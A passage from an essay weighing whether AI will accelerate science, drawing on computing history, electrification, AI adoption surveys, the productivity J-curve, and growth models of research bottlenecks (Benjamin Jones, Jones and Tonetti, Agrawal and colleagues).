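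In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call machine learning a fundamental change from the first wave of computerisation, because nobody has to write out the steps for the computer to follow. Scientists can now also describe an analysis in ordinary language and have a language model write the program.

However, describing a task can be laborious. Google said that its agents had built the operating system from a single prompt, but that prompt was many thousands of lines long. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues point out that nobody outside Google knows how many attempts it took to write the prompt. Most laboratory analyses are much simpler than an operating system, and a few sentences may be enough to describe one.

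A scientist in 1955 who had already decided what to compute still faced days or weeks of coding. Coding therefore caused part of computing's slow effect, which the delegation argument explains by the need for people to decide what to compute. AI has largely removed that coding work, whether or not anyone lets it choose the question.

### Data, and the work that computers created

Early computers could only use data that someone had put into a form they could read. In the 1950s and 1960s, particle physicists photographed the tracks that particles left in tanks of liquid called bubble chambers. Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley employed people to scan the photographs and measure the tracks with machines that punched the coordinates onto cards for a computer. Biology's data took longer to build up. The Protein Data Bank, the archive of measured protein shapes, opened in 1971 with seven structures.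 Nearly fifty years later, AlphaFold's developers could draw on more than 100,000.

Computing in particle physics created work for people as well as saving it. The measurers' cards at Berkeley would have been useless without a computer to read them. By the early 2000s the work had changed but not disappeared. In Physics World's *How AI can help and hopefully not hinder physics*, a physicist who worked at the Fermilab collider at that time recalls days of "laboriously sifting through data looking for signs of new particles".

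If AI follows the same pattern, hypotheses that are easy to generate will create work for people, who will have to prepare data, run tests and judge results. The pattern may not hold, because AI may be able to do some of these new tasks too. A computer in 1960 could not have taken over measuring photographs, but a current AI system can often read a scanned table or a page of untidy notes.

AI cannot use information that nobody has recorded. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan lists digitisation and open data among the complements that become more valuable as automation increases. He also argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. In science, that would often mean making new measurements.

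### Training, and how quickly people took up AI

The University of Cambridge began a diploma course in computing in 1953, and Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States in 1962. Many scientists who could have used early computers had finished their education before such courses existed.

People need far less training to type a question into a chatbot, and they adopted generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) faster than they adopted the internet or the personal computer. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer had reached the same level after three, the earliest point researchers could measure.

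The same survey project put the share at 45 percent by late 2024, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). The paper also found that AI had spread faster at work than the personal computer did. An earlier version described the two as about equally fast at work, so the lead there may be small. AI's lead in overall use is much wider, and that use has kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62 percent in May 2026.

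We can learn little from these comparisons about how fast AI will change anyone's work. AI's lead is partly due to price, since a family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy one, while someone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows that AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies, but also that technologies in general have been spreading faster over time.

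Most people also use AI lightly. In late 2024, 27 percent of American workers had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10 percent used it every workday. Workers used it during between 1 and 7 percent of all working hours. Averaged over all workers, including nonusers, they reported saving 1.4 percent of their working hours, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they performed, and which of those they did with AI. In four out of five occupations surveyed from August 2025 to May 2026, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but the share passed 70 percent in only one in six occupations and for no single task. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they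 use AI.

One possible reason is that training is still an obstacle, though a smaller one. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose work includes one task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. This would make sense if learning to use AI well takes a one-time effort, which people make when they see a clear benefit. If so, people will use AI more as they gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

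*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives a more extreme example of shallow use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. So part of the apparent slowness in learning was a design problem, which a company could fix quickly.

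### Dynamos, computers and the reorganisation of work

Access to a technology can also come decades before people reorganise their work around it. Electricity is the standard example. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, but in 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power. These figures come from the economic historian Paul David, cited in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

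David's *Computer and Dynamo* draws a parallel between this history and the computer's. The dynamo in the title is a machine that generates electricity. His explanation starts with the steam-powered factory. According to History News Network, one huge engine drove the whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners arranged the factory on several floors around the engine and placed each machine where the belts could reach it.

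At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this gave almost no gain in productivity. The large gains came only once each machine had its own small motor, which made the overhead shafts unnecessary. Architects could then design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through them. But few owners would tear down a sound building for this, and people first had to work out the new layouts. By around 1920, electric motors supplied about half of factory power, and factory productivity grew rapidly over the next decade.

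David made his comparison because computers seemed to be in the same position. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation now known as Solow's paradox. Growth in American productivity, or output per hour of work, eventually rose to 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell to 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2016.

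Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw the paradox returning with AI in the 2010s and considered four explanations. The hopes for AI could be false. The statistics could be missing its benefits. A few firms could be capturing the gains, with much of the benefit wasted in the fight over them. Or the benefits could be real but delayed while firms build up enough of the technology and develop its complements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the last explanation, partly because it allows both the optimists and the statistics to be right. They also show that slow growth in one decade is almost no help in predicting growth in the next. Since 1948, American labour productivity growth in one ten-year period has explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the following one.

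Their productivity J-curve describes how the delay would look in the statistics. Suppose that the baker and her staff, ten people in all, bake 1,000 loaves a day, or 100 each. She buys a new system and takes two people off baking for a year to record every batch, retrain the others and rearrange the kitchen. Output falls to 800 loaves. A statistician would calculate

measured productivity = Q / L = 800 / 10 = 80

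where Q is the number of loaves and L the number of workers. But the two people have also produced something valuable, a better way of running the bakery. If this investment, I, is worth 200 loaves a day, then

productivity including the investment = (Q + I) / L = (800 + 200) / 10 = 100

so nothing has really been lost. The next year all ten people bake again and produce 1,200 loaves. Measured productivity jumps to 120, and this time the statistician gives the technology too much credit, because part of the gain is a return on the unrecorded work of the year before. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

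The J-curve is limited as a guide to AI because a technology that will disappoint can start with the same dip. Forecasters can learn from a dip only if they can show that firms or laboratories are making the hidden investment. The size of the eventual gain is also uncertain. Krugman accepts that the history of electricity helped economists predict the delayed benefit from computers, but gives equal weight to how early the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s ended. He also points out that the great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies.

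So far, AI's record resembles the early stages of both previous cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable gains within narrow tasks, but the evidence for whole economies is early and mixed.

A laboratory that uses AI to tidy up its code and draft its papers is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large motor. To get more from AI, the laboratory might have to record its failed experiments, buy equipment that software can control, and hire people to run many small tests instead of a few large ones. These changes take money and years, but many are easier than rebuilding a factory, and a new laboratory can adopt them from the start.

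### Trust in results

Scientists had to learn when to trust computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The program went through well over a thousand cases, too many to check by hand, and many mathematicians were uneasy about accepting the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt by using another kind of program, a proof checker, to verify every step.

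Unreliable arithmetic rarely slowed computing. A computer that adds two numbers correctly today will almost certainly do so tomorrow, and once programmers find an error in a program, they can fix it for good. A language model, by contrast, can answer one question correctly and invent the answer to the next in the same confident style. Lawyers have cited court cases that a chatbot made up.

This adds a cost that calculation mostly didn't have. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, checking an AI system's answer takes v hours, and a share p of the answers are wrong, so that the person has to do the task after all. If the AI system's own time is negligible, using it takes v + p × h hours on average, and it saves time only when

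v < (1 − p) × h

If an AI system gets one answer in five wrong on a ten-hour task, using it saves time only if checking an answer takes less than eight hours. If checking takes two hours, the average is four hours per task, including the time to redo wrong answers. But if the only way to check an answer is to repeat a ten-hour experiment, the AI system saves nothing. This calculation also omits the errors that the checker misses, which may do the most harm.

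Unreliable AI is much more useful when it is checking people's work. If a doctor asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan, a false alarm takes only a minute to dismiss, and catching a real problem may be very valuable. Scientists can also use AI to check their own drafts and analyses.

The need for trust can hold back a technology for a long time where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether someone is likely to commit a crime. Most of these uses still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

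### Experiments and institutions

Max Perutz began taking X-ray pictures of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937. He did not have its structure until 1959, although the EDSAC computer had been running at Cambridge since 1949. The pictures lacked some of the information he needed to work out the structure. In 1953 he found that he could recover it by attaching mercury atoms to the protein and comparing the new pictures with the old. He then needed a computer to calculate the structure, but a faster computer could not have supplied the missing information.

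Institutions could even add steps while computers were getting faster. The United States already required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 it began requiring them to show in well-controlled studies that the drug also worked. Patients benefited, but faster computers could not shorten the time that trial participants took to respond to treatment.

These obstacles carry over to AI more completely than any of the others. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives a reason to think they may now be worse. Earlier technologies have already sped up many of the easy steps, so AI tends to improve parts of the work that are no longer the bottleneck. The remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of failing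 to modernise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count research among the fields where competition can offset the gains from AI. If AI lets every laboratory write twice as many grant applications, each laboratory has roughly the same chance of funding as before, but reviewers have twice as much to read.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor place these obstacles within a general account of how a technology comes to have an effect. They distinguish methods, such as language models, from the applications that companies build with them, and both from adoption. Early in adoption, individuals learn to use a product; later, organisations, laws and habits change. In his talk, Narayanan describes how to measure each stage and what limits its speed.

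| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps people | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
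| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Better methods do not remove the limits in the last two rows, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. For the same reason, they think neither a disappointing new model nor a spectacular one should change anyone's mind about the timescale.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption can hold back the methods themselves. Self-driving cars improved by driving on real roads, which produced the data for the next improvement. But safety limited how many cars a company could put on the road at each step, so the process took more than two decades. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. In their account, each advance depends on feedback from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central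 difference from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a company develops superintelligent AI in relative isolation.

Narayanan uses radiology as an example of the gap between what AI can do and the effect it has. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the expected growth to any particular ability in which radiologists still beat AI. A research project could be similar, in which case an AI system that performed well at each stage might still be unable to run the whole project.

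### The replies

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, answers that Narayanan and Kapoor have been watching the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its main example is medicine. A hospital that wanted an AI tool for predicting sepsis had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its doctors, and there are still no good tools for this. Yet one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, which they could do without a purchase, a committee or training sessions. On this view, AI spreads easily because it can fit into existing work much as an assistant would, so nobody has to redesign the workplace first.

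It is uncertain how deep such use goes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, so both figures could be right.

The point about aggressive adopters may apply better to science than to medicine. A laboratory that ignores AI can still read about discoveries other laboratories make with it, whereas a hospital that ignores AI gains nothing from another hospital's use of it. A few enthusiastic groups could therefore speed up a whole field, though they would still depend on cautious people to replicate their results or approve trials.

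The AI Futures Project also objects to using hours of work as a measure, because a short conversation can settle an important decision. The objection is fair for research, where one good hypothesis may be worth more than a year of faster typing. The project's claim that current levels of use are the lowest they will ever be is less convincing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that one of three surveys found a recent fall in the use of AI at work, and that firms in most of the countries it covers expect to use generative AI less over the next three years.

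Another reply concerns self-driving cars. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the task does not inherently require two decades. The AI Futures Project concludes that development has taken that long because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could improve. If it is right, AI would need fewer experiments to learn the same amount, which would help most in fields that now need many quick tests and least in those that wait for one long trial.

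Slow organisations might also lose out to faster ones. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) takes up an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that a technology able to improve itself doesn't necessarily spread itself. Schumpeterian displacement, in which new firms drive out old ones, could get around this problem because the new firms have no old habits to change. Something like this happened with electricity, because a new factory could start with the better layout. The same pressure is weaker in science. New organisations can't displace a drug regulator, and universities seldom go bankrupt, but start-up companies and new institutes can compete with universities for money and staff.

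Other critics question the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology (2026)* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with what came before. That objection is sound, because a much faster process could also start slowly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a related complaint. In an interview, Narayanan foresaw AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most big decisions, and a system that capable hardly seems "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for any powerful general purpose technology, including electricity, so the dispute is partly about a label. But such a system could presumably help plan the reorganisation that is supposed to take so long.

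### Computers that helped to build computers

The AI Futures Project expects rapid change mainly because AI can speed up AI development. AI companies can use their own models as soon as they have them, they face little regulation, and they are good at using AI. Better AI would then produce still better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Using a technology to improve itself has precedents in computing. In 1962, programmers at MIT had a LISP compiler (a program that translates LISP code into machine code) that could compile itself. In the early 1970s, engineers at Berkeley released SPICE, a program that simulates an electronic circuit before anyone builds it. Later chips contained so many components that nobody could have designed them without computers. Each generation of computers thus helped people make the next, and computers improved enormously for decades. Yet they took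 about forty years to move beyond what David, in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, called a "specialized and limited role" in organisations.

People can delegate more of the work to AI than they could to SPICE. SPICE calculated how a circuit would behave, but engineers decided what to build and what to try next. An AI agent can propose a change to how a model learns, write the code, run the test and use the result to choose the next change. These experiments run on computers, so the slow stages that hold back biology matter much less, though the agent still needs computing time.

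Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect the share of automated work to rise gradually, with no sudden start to self-improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that continuous progress can still be very fast. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a better model can do about obstacles outside the AI company. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better technology can't overcome many of these limits, although they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

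## What growth models say about bottlenecks in research

Several economists have recently built models that express the delegation and bottleneck arguments in terms of a few numbers. The models use an idea production function, a formula for how fast research turns effort into new ideas. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend heavily on whether AI enters that formula. Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55 percent over ten years. His estimate leaves out changes to science, which he thinks are unlikely to be large within that time, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) point out in *AI in Science* (the book chapter, not the report by Codreanu and colleagues).

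### A formula for research with bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large number of tasks that either people or machines carry out. (He is not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections, whose work comes up again below.) "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers. His formula is

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

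| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | What the researchers want to improve, such as survival with a heart disease |
| r | The output of one research task |
| θ | The strength of bottlenecks, which is greater the further θ is below zero |
| φ | Whether past progress makes further progress easier (above zero) or harder (below zero) |
| ζ | A constant that sets the scale |
| γ | The automation share, or the fraction of tasks that machines do |
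| M | The average productivity of machines at those tasks |
| H | The productivity of people at the tasks they do |

The output of a machine task is the machine's productivity times the amount of machinery, and the output of a human task is H times the amount of labour. Researchers divide a fixed budget among the tasks to progress as fast as possible.

The value of θ determines what kind of average the formula takes. Suppose there are only two tasks, one with an output of 1 and the other with an output of 100:

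| θ | Kind of average | Result | Result if the second output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | Infinite |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 | Infinite |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

When θ is below zero, the weaker task limits the result however good the other becomes. Many economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It equals 1/(1 − θ), so it is one half when θ is −1. When the elasticity is below one, every input is essential.

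Computer scientists know the harmonic case as Amdahl's law. If a program spends a sixth of its time on one job, making that job instant makes the whole program only 1.2 times as fast, because the other five sixths of the running time remain.

### The ceilings on progress

Benjamin Jones's main examples set θ at −1 and give machines a third of research spending. The second figure is roughly what American and OECD statistics show for everything other than labour. With θ at −1, his solution for the best use of the budget simplifies to

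rate of progress = constant × budget / (A + B)²

A = γ × √(cost of machines / M)

B = (1 − γ) × √(wage / H)

A stands for the machine tasks and B for the human ones. A's share of the sum equals the machines' share of spending, so we can calculate the limits using starting values of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

1. Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. A falls to zero, and progress speeds up by 1 / (2/3)² = 2.25 times.
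2. They also take over 25 percent of the tasks that people do. B falls to 2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2, and the ceiling rises to 1 / (1/2)² = 4 times.
3. They take over 90 percent of those tasks instead. B falls to 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/15, and the ceiling is 15² = 225 times.

The formula has a square because there are two separate gains. In the first case, machine tasks no longer hold up the other tasks, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. Machine tasks also no longer cost anything, so the team can spend its whole budget on people instead of two thirds of it. That gives 1.5 times as much human work, so the combined gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

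The ceiling of 2.25 times for AI that takes over no new tasks is generous, because better AI doesn't make a telescope or a building infinitely productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the ceiling drops to 1.44 times. Even so, raising productivity growth by about that factor, from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, would make people roughly 50 times richer in 150 years instead of 15 times.

Automating more tasks doesn't help much either if the machines are mediocre. If machines start out doing half of all research tasks and then take over the rest without getting better on average, progress again speeds up by a factor of 2.25, even though no tasks are left for humans.

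These results show what very fast progress would require. Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten, a tenfold acceleration. With θ at −1, AI can't achieve this, however intelligent it is, unless it takes over slightly more than half of the tasks biologists now do. If it takes over 80 percent of them, machines need to become only about ten times as productive. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of a tenfold acceleration if people still had to do most of a biologist's tasks in the laboratory.

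The ceilings are also very sensitive to θ. In general, the ceiling is 1 divided by the remaining human part, raised to the power 1 − 1/θ. Applying this to three values of θ gives:

| Human tasks that machines take over | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.7 times |
| 25 percent | 8 times | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| 90 percent | 3,375 times | 225 times | 37 times |

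### Better machines or more tasks

The model separates the automation share from M, two things that histories of computing tend to conflate. Computers raised the automation share when they replaced people using desk calculators. After that, they mostly increased M by getting faster at calculations they already did. If every machine in research had improved about 100,000-fold, as computers did between 1945 and 1970, the formula at θ = −1 would give progress 2.24 times as fast, compared with 2.04 times for a hundredfold improvement.

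People claim that AI differs from earlier computing because it can raise γ. In this model, the small effect of ever faster calculation is a poor guide to the effect of a technology that takes over proposing hypotheses and designing tests. That favours the delegation argument. But the model also supports the central point of the bottleneck argument, because the tasks left to people still determine the maximum speed-up. Someone can consistently believe that bottlenecks are strong and that AI will speed up science 200-fold, if they also believe that AI will take over nine tenths of human research tasks. The disagreement is then mostly about how many tasks AI can take over in a given field, and how soon.

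The two effects aren't entirely separate. As the cost of calculation fell, simulation became practical and replaced some experiments. New machines also create new tasks for people, which is one reason that, as Bronwyn Hall notes in her discussion of the paper, people still do a large share of the important tasks in particle physics.

### Whether computing's record proves that bottlenecks are strong

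Benjamin Jones uses the history of computing as evidence about θ. Inverting the matrix for one large regression (a standard way of estimating how variables are related) would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. He takes this as a strong sign that θ is well below zero, and makes much the same argument about microscopes, telescopes and AlphaFold.

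The example rules out the case without bottlenecks. A lifetime contains about 40 million minutes, so if regression arithmetic were 2 percent of an economist's tasks and θ were 1, economics would have sped up several hundred thousand times. But the example is consistent with both strong and mild bottlenecks. At θ = 0, progress is multiplied by the improvement raised to the power of the task's share, which is 40,000,000^0.02, or about 1.42. An acceleration that small, spread over several decades, would be hard to notice. A small share of the work can therefore explain the lack of a noticeable acceleration almost as well as a very negative θ.

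We also can't observe how economics would have fared without computers. Bloom and colleagues, whom Benjamin Jones cites on this point, found that in many fields each unit of research effort has been producing less growth over time. If problems got harder as computers got faster, computers could have helped a great deal without any visible acceleration.

Jones's more direct evidence is an estimate that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They studied teams in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. This means that a strong researcher working with a weak one produces results closer to the weak one's level. But the estimate comes from differences among people, not among machines. Jones acknowledges this and says that the same principles apply. They may not, because a weak co-author can introduce errors that a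 strong one doesn't catch, whereas a slow stage of research delays the others without spoiling their work.

A team's results also reflect the colleagues and methods its members have at the time. Over a longer period, researchers can reorganise around whatever is scarce. When regressions became easy to run, economists could study questions that they could answer from the existing tax records of millions of people. A laboratory with unlimited analysis and few experiments would likewise tend towards problems that need more analysis and fewer experiments. If so, the θ that matters over twenty years may be closer to zero than the one measured in teams, and the table above shows how much difference that would make. This adjustment has limits, though, because finding out whether a drug works in people requires giving it to people.

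Jones proposes a better way to measure θ. Researchers would break a real project into its tasks, improve the help available for some of them, and see how the final result changed. *PaperBench*, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already has 8,316 separately graded tasks. In 2025 the best system could do 21 percent of the replication work, which Jones would use as an estimate of γ. With an experiment like this, researchers could measure how the tasks combine instead of guessing, although the answer may be quite different for machine learning than for cell biology.

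### A hundred million times more transistors

Charles Jones makes the same argument for the whole economy. Each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive, because people still have to choose the calculations and the hypotheses. In the published version of his essay, which Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes, he adds that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet transformed life without changing America's long-run growth rate, which has been about 2 percent a year in income per person for 150 years. Many of these inventions also automated some research work.

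Steady 2 percent growth is ambiguous evidence. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones raises the possibility that these inventions kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could be very important and still only keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer.

The share of American income that goes to computers is more telling. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. They spent a smaller share, as one would expect with an elasticity of substitution below one. The earlier rise fits too, because automating new tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, while improving machines at tasks they already do lowers it.

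Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a simple formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive in one part of the economy and nothing else changes:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is that part's share of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at one half, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 percent richer. For work that makes up a third of the economy, the gain is 50 percent, or a factor of 1.5. Benjamin Jones gets a factor of 2.25, which is 1.5 times 1.5, from the same share and elasticity because he lets researchers move the money they save on machines to people. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti keep the amount of everything else fixed, so they count only the first factor of 1.5.

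These results depend on σ as much as the ceilings on research depend on θ. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain from automating a third of the economy drops from 50 to 19 percent. The published essay also gives 19 percent, but for automating half the economy, which corresponds to a σ of 0.2.

### Freezing the automated tasks of 1950

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much of past growth came from automation. They look at total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from additional workers and equipment. This productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023.

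To find out how many tasks machines had taken over, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these estimates with official statistics, Jones and Tonetti concluded that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They split productivity growth as follows:

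productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead over people

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The baseline, which includes people getting better at their tasks, contributed nothing. Almost all growth came from the second term, where machines' share of income matters as much as their lead. If machines had kept improving but never taken over a task that people did in 1950, each improvement would have made their fixed set of tasks cheaper, and their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent. According to Jones and Tonetti, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared.

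Benjamin Jones's model of research has the same pattern. Making machines better at a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, and most of the gain comes from giving them more tasks.

The 87 percent figure is much less certain than the pattern. It drops to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. It also relies on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, the machines' lead over people in private business shrinks from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no corresponding figure for the lost growth. They label the paper preliminary, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that in February they attributed only about half of past growth to automation.

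Their measure of how fast tasks pass from people to machines is useful for forecasting science. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. If research followed the pace of private business, machines would need about 17 years to take over a quarter of the tasks that scientists do now and 135 years to take over 90 percent. At the computer industry's pace, they would need about 7 and 55 years. Nobody has measured the pace for research itself, but the most optimistic forecasts would require a large break with these past rates. Reaching 90 percent within ten years would take a rate of over 20 percent a year.

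### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which machines help produce both goods and new ideas. Ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two speeds of improvement.

In the first future, AI continues the past, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the March 2026 version, growth accelerates, but only to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Revisions have changed the details but not the overall picture. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quoted in February put output 19 percent higher by 2060. The March version puts income per person that year 13 percent above its old trend, and Charles Jones's slides from May put it 15 percent above.

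In the second future, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In the slides, growth starts at 4.7 percent a year, passes 7 percent in 2030 and reaches 13 percent in 2040. In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income means that the model has broken down, but this result does show that weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it. If even 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve.

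Both futures extrapolate from the history of automation, one from the whole economy and the other from its fastest-changing industry, and they differ enormously by 2040. Choosing between them therefore requires more than the historical record; it requires some reason to think AI will resemble one of these more than the other. A forecaster who uses "the history of computing" as a guide also has to decide whether that means how computers affected other industries or how computers themselves improved.

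### Stages that multiply

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl reach a different result because their stages of research combine in a different way. They divide research into generating questions, ideas, designs and tests, and define

productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

The example is a search for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. The first term is the chance that the team thinks of a question in a given period, and the second reflects its chance of finding an idea that points to a suitable family of molecules. The third is the hit rate of the molecules it picks for testing. The last is the number of tests each scientist can perform.

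Since the terms multiply, a tenfold gain in any one of them, such as AI raising the hit rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, raises productivity tenfold. If we instead treat the four stages as equally expensive tasks in Benjamin Jones's model, with θ at −1, a tenfold gain in one stage would make progress only 1.45 times as fast, and an infinite gain would make it 1.78 times as fast.

The multiplying form also has limits, because three of its four terms depend on probabilities, which cannot exceed one. A team that already finds a good question half the time can at most double its output by getting better at this, while a team that finds one 1 time in 100 has far more room to improve.

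Agrawal and his co-authors also assume that a team always has enough scientists to run every test it needs. With a better hit rate, the team therefore makes the same number of discoveries in a year with fewer scientists, which is why productivity per scientist goes up. Science as a whole moves faster only if the scientists no longer needed can start other projects, which would require more questions, equipment and money.

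The model is designed to avoid explosive growth. Twenty existing ideas can form more than a million combinations, and each new idea doubles that number. If researchers could search a fixed fraction of these combinations, growth would soon become implausibly fast. The model therefore assumes that the number they can usefully search grows only in proportion to the number of ideas. This fits the past, when growth did not explode, but it also assumes that AI won't change how search scales.

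The two forms disagree because they describe different kinds of improvement. Time and cost add up across the stages of a project, whereas the chances of success multiply. A simple formula has room for both:

weeks per discovery = (weeks to find a hypothesis + weeks to test it) / hit rate

A laboratory that needs one week to find a hypothesis and four to test it, with 1 in 20 hypotheses proving correct, makes a discovery every 100 weeks on average. If AI makes finding hypotheses instant but no more accurate, the average wait falls to 80 weeks, as Amdahl's law would predict. If AI instead raises the success rate to 1 in 2 but saves no time on each hypothesis, the wait falls to 10 weeks. The time needed for testing can therefore severely limit the gains from finding hypotheses faster without limiting the gains from finding better ones.

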